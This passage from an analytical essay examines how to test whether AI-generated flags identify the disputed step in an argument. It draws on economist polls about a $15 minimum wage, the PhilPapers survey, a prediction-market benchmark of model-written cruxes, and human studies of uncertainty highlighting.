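Agreement outnumbered disagreement by three to one in 2021, but this is weaker evidence against step 2 than it looks. The 2021 statement was only that employment would fall, and an economist can think that it would fall slightly and still accept that few jobs are lost. Several panellists complained about this in their comments on the Kent Clark Center website. Judith Chevalier of Yale pointed out that the statement didn't include "substantially", and Abhijit Banerjee of MIT asked how to vote if wages doubled and employment fell by 1 percent. Richard Schmalensee, also of MIT, made nearly the same comment in both years, that employment would probably fall but it wasn't clear that it would fall a lot. Someone with that view would agree with the 2021 statement but not with the 2015 one.

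Readers make the same mistake when they summarise the polls. Harsanyi describes the 26 percent in 2015 as believing that a $15 minimum wage would lower employment, leaving out the word "substantially". The results may also differ between the two years because the 2015 statement described a gradual increase and the 2021 vote took place during the pandemic, which several economists mentioned. A better test of a flag on step 2 would replace "few" with a number, for instance by asking whether more than one in fifty affected workers would lose their jobs.

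The comments are more useful than the votes for finding the disputed step. In 2015 Eric Maskin of Harvard wrote that the increase was so big that "I'm not sure previous studies tell us very much". Larry Samuelson of Yale made a similar point about estimates based on small changes. In 2021 Michael Greenstone of Chicago was uncertain partly because existing studies don't cover an increase of that size. These economists doubted the inference from smaller increases to a much larger one, not the findings about the smaller increases, so a flag on that inference would be more precise than one on step 2 as a whole. Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth worried instead that rural areas would suffer while many cities would barely be affected.

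A model may need to flag even its summary of past research. *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2021) starts from the "absence of agreement on what the research literature says" about minimum wages and jobs, so a model that supports step 2 with "most studies find small effects" has added another claim that informed people dispute.

No vote in the table covers step 3 or 3a. The closest question is from 2013, when a plurality, by Harsanyi's account, thought that a $9 minimum wage indexed to inflation could bring net benefits. That question was about a different policy, and economists have no special authority on how much a lost job should count against a raise. So the panel can support a flag on step 2 but can't show that step 2 was a better step to flag than step 3.

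### What votes on conclusions leave out

Philosophy has much larger surveys. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to philosophers around the world, and 1,785 responded. Most of the questions listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* are about which position someone holds, such as physicalism or non-physicalism about the mind. The answers show that a conclusion is disputed, but two philosophers who both reject physicalism may have different objections to the same argument for it.

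The survey's question about zombies comes closer to what a test of flags needs. In this debate a zombie is a being that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. A well-known argument against physicalism runs as follows:

(1) Zombies are conceivable.

(2) If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.

(3) If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.

(4) So physicalism is false.

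Respondents could answer that zombies are inconceivable, that they are conceivable but not possible, or that they are possible. The first answer rejects step 1 and the second rejects step 2, so the votes show how many respondents reject each step. Someone testing flags could write similar questions for any argument, with one answer for each step a reader might reject.

Each expert should report only their own verdict, even though asking a single expert to guess what the others think would cost less. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) asked philosophers to estimate the results of their 2009 survey and found that the estimates were often quite inaccurate. They also found that a few underlying components predict much of the variation in philosophers' views. An expert's verdicts on eight steps are probably related in the same way, so a test shouldn't count them as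 eight independent pieces of evidence.

Surveys also don't show whether someone who rejects a step would accept the conclusion if the step were true. Recorded debates can help, because people explain what follows from their claims. *Why They Disagree* uses podcast discussions of AI risk this way, sorting the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones to find where they disagree. A transcript shows which premises people defend in public, but the adversarial collaboration suggests that those may not be the ones that would change their minds.

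### Scoring a question by how the market reacts

Later events can show whether an answer really changed people's beliefs. CruxBench, a test that Dai and colleagues published in September 2026, does this with prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The researchers started with 108,101 markets on Polymarket and kept 293. They left out sports, cryptocurrency, weather and markets with little trading. Each remaining question then goes through four stages:

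1. A model reads the question and up to ten news articles from before a particular period, usually of 30 days. It can't search the web.
2. It writes one crux, a yes-or-no question that should have an answer within the period and should change beliefs about the market question.
3. A second model searches the news to find out whether the crux had an answer, what it was and when it became known.
4. A program compares the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after it.

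If the price was p before and p′ after, the crux's score is KL(p′‖p), the KL divergence used earlier to compare two readers' beliefs. A crux too vague to have a definite answer scores zero.

The market shows the reaction to only one of the two answers, so a single score can be badly misleading, but averaging over many questions corrects for this if prices are well calibrated. In a market with reader A's beliefs from case 1, the price of the policy is 0.76 and the step "few jobs are lost" has a probability of 0.8. If few jobs are lost, the price rises to 0.9 and the score is 0.09 bits. If many are lost, the price drops to 0.2 and the score is 1.00 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, the two scores average 0.28 bits, which is the value of information calculated earlier.

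The fall in entropy has the same average as KL divergence, but Dai and colleagues prefer KL divergence because it is never negative and usually varies less from question to question. In their example, a scandal cuts a candidate's chances of winning from 0.9 to 0.5. This is plainly important news, and it scores 0.74 bits by KL divergence, but it scores −0.53 bits by the fall in entropy because the outcome is now less certain.

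They tested eight models and added two benchmarks for comparison. One is the average score of a randomly chosen hour in the period. The other is the score of the best hour, which is known only in hindsight.

| Source of the crux or the moment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 bits |
| Five other models | 0.009 to 0.012 bits |
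| Random hour | 0.007 bits |
| Best hour in hindsight | 0.129 bits |

For a market at 50 percent, these numbers correspond to a price move to about 55 percent for a random hour, 57 for Claude Opus 4.6's average crux, and 71 for the best hour. Only the top three models did significantly better than the random hour, and the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 0.009 to 0.023, so the order of the models is uncertain. The best hour isn't a realistic target, since the largest price change may have come from something nobody could have foreseen.

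All three companies have released stronger models since. Dai and colleagues couldn't include the newest ones because the events took place between September 2025 and March 2026, and those models' training text might include the outcomes. Newer models would probably do better, since scores on the test correlated at 0.90 with a general index of model ability, although that figure comes from only eight models. Researchers could test them fairly by having them write cruxes for markets that are still open and then waiting for the outcomes.

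The researchers also tested whether the cruxes improved forecasts by telling three other models the eventual answer to each crux and asking them to predict the answer to the market question. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only slightly, although they had moved the market almost as much as Claude's. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes were about public announcements or statements of intent, which seem to be weaker evidence than actions.

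### Credit for the right event at the right time

Small differences in wording can greatly change a crux's score. Traders in one market bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. On October 25 French authorities announced the arrest of two suspects, and the price rose from about 0.24 to 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether police would arrest and charge a suspect. It scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests.

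The first question is better for a reader who wants to know when to check the news. The difference hardly matters for a flag, because both models had identified the same uncertainty. Comparing flags only by wording would have the opposite problem, since two similarly worded questions can have different answers. Among pairs of cruxes that were very similar in meaning, 24 percent had opposite answers.

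A more serious weakness is that the score depends on when a crux is answered and not on its content, so a vague question can earn full credit by coinciding with important news. Another market was on whether NewJeans, a Korean pop group in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. On November 12, an announcement of the group's return sent the price up sharply. GPT-5.4's crux was whether the group or its label would announce talks about restarting group activities, and it scored 0.50 bits. Llama-3.3-70B's crux got the same score, but it was only whether the members would make a public statement about their plans, which they could have done without any prospect of returning.

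Dai and colleagues acknowledge this attribution problem. They have to assume that the answer caused any price change around the time it arrived, though other news may have arrived the same day or traders may have anticipated the answer. In 64 percent of cases the answer was "no" because the deadline passed without the event, and the price may only have fluctuated as usual. The random hour roughly indicates the size of these fluctuations, and its score is nearly half of the best model's. Averaging over many cruxes makes the test usable for comparing models, but a single crux's score would be a very noisy reward for training.

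A market price also combines everyone's views, so it doesn't show who disagreed with whom. If news moves the price from 50 to 60 percent, all the traders may have shifted a little, or one camp may have shifted a lot while the other ignored the news. CruxBench can therefore test value of information but not value of discrimination. It also needs market questions that events can settle, such as whether Congress will pass a $15 minimum wage, so it can't be used for questions about whether Congress should pass one.

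For policy arguments, later events are most useful for checking factual steps. Before a state raises its minimum wage to $15, researchers could ask economists how confident they are in the policy and how their confidence would change if many or few jobs were lost. They could ask again once the employment figures are published. If the figures clearly show the effect on jobs and the economists' views stay the same, their views of the policy didn't depend much on step 2, even if they had said they would. The employment figures alone wouldn't show whether step 2 deserved a flag, because a forecast can turn out to be correct even if half of economists had rejected it.

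### A test with invented numbers

A direct test of flags could use 200 arguments, each with eight numbered steps. For each argument, two experts who doubt the conclusion would separately mark the step that best explains their doubt. The model would flag one step without seeing their choices.

A flag placed at random matches an expert's choice one time in eight, or 12.5 percent. Suppose the two experts choose the same step in 50 percent of the arguments, and the model matches a randomly chosen expert in 40 percent. The model has then covered

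(40 − 12.5) / (50 − 12.5) = 73 percent

of the distance from chance to an expert. The 40 percent has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 points, so the true rate is probably between 33 and 47 percent. The experts' 50 percent is just as uncertain. If the two errors are independent, the 73 percent could easily be anything from about 50 to 95.

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that for every argument 70 percent of experts would choose one step and 30 percent another. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular step matches an expert 70 percent of the time. This model has covered 126 percent of the distance. It predicts experts' choices better than a single expert does, which is the purpose of a flag, but it is not necessarily better at economics.

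Random choice is also too easy a baseline. If experts often object to the last premise before the conclusion, a program that always flags step 7 might match them 30 percent of the time, and the model would have closed only half the gap between that program and an expert. A second baseline could flag the longest step. A third should flag the step to which the model assigns the lowest probability of being true. If the trained model does no better than that, it has learned to report its own probability estimates and may be unable to predict which steps other people would dispute. Comparing it with the original model, given a good prompt and no extra training, would show whether the training was worth the money.

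Two hundred arguments are too few to reliably detect small improvements over these baselines. If the untrained model scores 33 percent on them and the trained model scores 40 percent, the difference could easily be luck. An 80 percent chance of detecting a seven-point improvement would require about 740 arguments if the two results are treated as independent, and fewer if both models tend to succeed on the same arguments.

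The topics in the test should be absent from the training data. A model that has seen hundreds of arguments about the minimum wage may have memorised that economists dispute the effect on jobs, and would then flag any sentence about jobs. Holding back individual arguments wouldn't reveal this, so the developers need to hold back whole topics. They also need plenty of them. If the 200 arguments cover 20 topics with ten arguments each, and results within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of arguments is

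200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 71

and the standard error rises from 3.5 to 5.8 points. Two hundred topics with one argument each would be much better, though the developers would have to find experts on all of them.

Some arguments should contain no contestable step, since a test in which every argument has one can't measure false alarms. It also helps to have one supporter of each conclusion accept or reject every step, because a step that the supporter also rejects may be a plain mistake that the model should have corrected. At 15 minutes per argument, the two sceptical experts would need 100 hours in total and the supporters another 50.

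The experts must give their verdicts before seeing any flags, because a flag could draw their attention to a step they would otherwise have accepted. Afterwards the developers can show them the flags and ask whether each one is fair. An expert who marked step 3 might agree that step 2 also deserved a flag, even though the first comparison counted that flag as a miss. But people may approve of almost any plausible flag, so the developers should mix in decoy flags on randomly chosen steps. If the experts call 80 percent of the model's flags fair but also 60 percent of the decoys, they are giving most of their approval out of politeness.

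## Showing flags to the people who judge the argument

A flag on the right step can still fail to help, because readers may ignore it, misread it or stop checking the rest of the argument. The most similar experiments marked the parts of an answer that a model was unsure of or that were likely to be wrong. The marks often changed what people looked at and believed, but seldom made their judgements more accurate.

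### Marking the uncertain parts

In the experiment most like flagging, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) gave 192 people in the US eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same model answers, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either a percentage for the whole answer, red shading on uncertain words, or a diagram that split the answer into claims for and against its conclusion, each with its own percentage.

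| What people saw | Correct | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| One percentage | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| A percentage for each claim | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Shading words made people agree with the model more often. The diagram, which most resembles a flagged argument, made people less sure of their own answers but also less inclined to check them. The estimated rate of web searches fell from 34 to 25 percent, and that of clicks on links from 56 to 32 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. The drop in checking could equally be due to the diagram's layout or to its percentages. The percentages came from an older model, GPT-4o mini, and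 better-calibrated percentages might have helped more.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a similar trade-off with reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 people in each group answered a question, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answered again. When the advice was wrong and differed from their first answer, people rejected it 44 percent of the time without highlights and 62 percent of the time with uncertain words highlighted. With highlights, they also followed good advice less often, 52 percent of the time instead of 66, though this drop could be due to chance. Accuracy didn't change significantly. People who saw highlights gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

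A one-sentence reminder to verify the advice worked better, and was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of following good advice to following bad advice. A test of flags should therefore include a group that sees a general warning, since a warning takes almost no effort to produce.

The choice of what to highlight also matters. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two kinds of highlight with 30 programmers who were using an AI tool to complete code. One marked the code the model had given the lowest probability, and the other marked the code a programmer was most likely to edit. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the likely edits were highlighted. This is encouraging for flags, which similarly mark what people are likely to object to rather than where the model is uncertain.

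Some of the benefit of a flagged argument may come just from laying out the steps. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find the faulty step in solutions to school maths problems. People detected 73.5 percent of errors in plain text and 80.6 to 85.6 percent in interactive layouts. The layouts used colour to help people track the numbers but did not mark the faulty step. A fair test of flags would compare the same numbered argument with and without the flag.

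### Stating confidence in words or numbers

Readers often can't tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Wording each explanation to fit the model's confidence narrowed both gaps.

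Small differences in wording can matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. A model that flags the claim that few jobs are lost, but is confident in it, can't honestly say that it isn't sure. It can say that economists disagree, but that wording is also impersonal and might have less effect.

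A confidence label can also persuade people whether or not it is accurate. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The researchers randomized whether the answer was right and, for most participants, whether it was labeled as high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high confidence 3.77 out of 5 and those labeled low confidence 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the label affected ratings as much as correctness did. The label's effect was similar for right and wrong answers.

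Readers might therefore take a flag as a sign that the step is false. Someone who sees a flag on "few jobs are lost" could conclude that many jobs would be lost, although the flag means only that some informed people think so. Adding a number to the flag doesn't necessarily prevent misreading. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Some switched between meanings during the interview. "About four in ten economists reject this step" is harder to misread than "40 percent".

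### What happens to the steps without a flag

The main risk of a flag is that readers check the flagged step and neglect the others. Suppose a reader without flags catches 60 percent of the faults in an argument, wherever they are. With flags, the reader catches 90 percent of the flagged faults but only 30 percent of the rest. If the flags cover a share *f* of the faults, the reader catches

0.9 × *f* + 0.3 × (1 − *f*) = 0.3 + 0.6 × *f*

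This is more than 0.6 only if *f* is above one half. The total rises to 75 percent if the flags cover 75 percent of the faults, and falls to 45 percent if they cover 25 percent. A model that found 40 percent of the faults would be doing far better than chance in a long argument, but its flags would still lower this reader's total slightly, to 54 percent.

The result depends heavily on how much less carefully the reader checks the unflagged steps. If the reader still caught 50 percent of the unflagged faults, the flags would help once they covered a quarter of all faults. If the reader checked the unflagged steps as carefully as before, any correct flag would help.

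*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives evidence that attention does shift. In its experiment, 29 developers looked for planted faults in programs. Some started from a ChatGPT review that identified 42 percent of the faults on average. Their final reviews contained a median of 50 percent, the same as reviews written without help, so the developers added little. They mostly kept to the lines ChatGPT had commented on. Across 24 reviews in each group, developers with ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines, and those without help commented on 484. The faults ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find, which would explain part of the result. When the supplied review identified every planted fault, developers usually kept them all.

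Professional translators responded less consistently. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 of them correct machine translations from English into Dutch or Italian, some with highlights on likely errors. The study's figures also allow a comparison with translators who worked on the same text without seeing the highlights:

| Share of text edited | Highlights hidden | Highlights shown |
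|---|---|---|
| Dutch, inside the highlights | 22–28% | 20–26% |
| Dutch, outside the highlights | 11–12% | 6–8% |
| Italian, inside the highlights | 11–18% | 25–37% |
| Italian, outside the highlights | 3–4% | 8–14% |

The ranges cover three ways of choosing the highlights. The Dutch translators who saw highlights edited the rest of the text much less, as in the invented example, while the Italian translators who saw them edited more everywhere. With only three translators for each kind of highlight in each language, personal habits could account for a lot of this. Fewer edits don't necessarily mean more missed errors, since some edits are a matter of taste. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of the serious errors the researchers had planted, although most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors.

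Readers may also assume that someone has checked the unmarked text, as *SpanUQ* (2026) warns in presenting a method for marking uncertain passages. That method is least likely to mark a false claim that the model repeats in every sample. Flags based on differences between rollouts have the same weakness. It would be honest to add a note that unflagged steps may also be disputed, but these experiments don't show whether readers would act on it.

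### How many flags, and when

More flags cover more of the contestable steps but give readers more to check. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) offers the clearest comparison. People corrected speech transcripts with no highlights or with doubtful words highlighted at one of two thresholds. They cut the error rate by 45 to 48 percent in all three conditions, with no significant difference between them. In the translation experiment, editing took longer when the highlights covered more of the text. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 proposed code changes. Developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were unnecessary or irrelevant, and changes took longer to complete on average. Two flags are probably manageable in a short argument like the one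 about the minimum wage, but ten flags in a twenty-step argument would give the reader little guidance.

The code-review experiment suggests that showing people the automated review only after they submit their own could keep them checking the unflagged steps, but it didn't test this. The experiment with law school questions can't show whether the order matters either, because everyone answered before seeing the advice. An overseer could mark the step they doubt most before seeing the model's flag. This takes longer, so it makes more sense for someone deciding whether to reward or deploy a model than for a voter with five minutes.

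### Objections and names

A flag could include the strongest objection to the step. This seems promising because people find more flaws when they can read critiques, and debates have helped human judges in some experiments. The programmers in the code-completion study also asked for explanations of the highlights. The medical diagram included claims against the answer, but everyone who saw them also saw the percentages, so we can't tell what the claims contributed.

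Adding the model's defence of the step to the flag could make readers less likely to question the step. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights on the facts that supported a model's answer. People checked answers about 15 seconds faster, but the highlights tended to make them believe the answer was right. If a flag on "few jobs are lost" came with a list of supporting studies, readers might find the step more convincing without learning why economists dispute it.

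Naming the people who dispute a step would give readers something to look up. Warren and colleagues came closest to testing this with messages such as "Plant experts agree" and a warning that not many sources gave the same instructions. These messages named nobody and appeared alongside icons for sources, so their separate effect is unknown. People rated this version highest for giving them enough information to assess the answer, but it scored only slightly higher than the lowest-rated display of confidence (3.50 out of 5 compared with 3.34). One message warned of possible disagreement "in the math world" about Newton's second law, which shows that a standard phrase can suggest a dispute that doesn't exist.

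Naming the people who reject a step could also distract readers from the objection itself. Someone who learns that café owners reject step 3a might dismiss the objection as self-interest without considering whether lost profits should count. An experiment could test this by giving every reader the same objection and varying whether it is attributed to café owners, economists or nobody.

### Finding divisive claims in Talk to the City

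Talk to the City, or T3C, is a tool that uses language models to summarise what many people said in interviews or surveys. It sorts their statements into topics and links each claim to a quotation. By default it puts the most common claims first. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype feature that looks for the most divisive ones instead:

1. For each topic, a model reads the participants' claims and writes a new statement that would split them as evenly as possible.
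2. It lists who would agree and who would disagree, and explains why.
3. A program compares every pair of these statements. For each participant, it adds 1 if they agree with one statement and disagree with the other, 0.5 if their view on either is unknown, and 0 if they take the same side on both.

The highest totals are meant to show where opinions diverge most, but the scoring can miss an even split. If five of ten people agree with two statements and the other five disagree with both, the pair scores 0, while a pair that nobody discussed scores 5. Users can avoid this problem by sorting single statements by how many people took a side.

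The developer tried the feature on essays about AI by up to ten authors or groups of authors, and traced some surprising results back to the text. The tool put Katja Grace on the wrong side of one statement because it extracted a view that her essay quoted from other people. The developer noticed near-duplicate statements, and was surprised that one run found no disagreement between Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin. These were spot checks, and the write-up doesn't report how often the tool put people on the right side, whether the essayists accepted their placement, or whether readers understood the debate better afterwards.

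The prompt also requires only that the statement split the participants, not that it identify what would change their minds. So a dispute that hardly affects the conclusion, such as the one about the history of the minimum wage, could rank near the top. Someone would still have to ask participants whether their conclusion depends on the statement.

### A test with readers

Reber and colleagues write that a human study would be needed to see whether cruxes extracted from finished rollouts help people make better forecasts. The experiments on marked uncertainty don't answer this, because their participants didn't see cruxes. Researchers could test it by giving cruxes to only some forecasters and comparing the two groups' scores once the outcomes are known.

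For policy arguments, researchers could instead ask readers which steps an informed opponent would reject and why, and compare their answers with opponents' recorded verdicts. Some arguments should have two contestable steps, with only one flagged. If readers shown the flag found the unflagged step less often than readers shown no flag, researchers could use the difference to work out how many of the contestable steps a model must flag before its flags do more good than harm.
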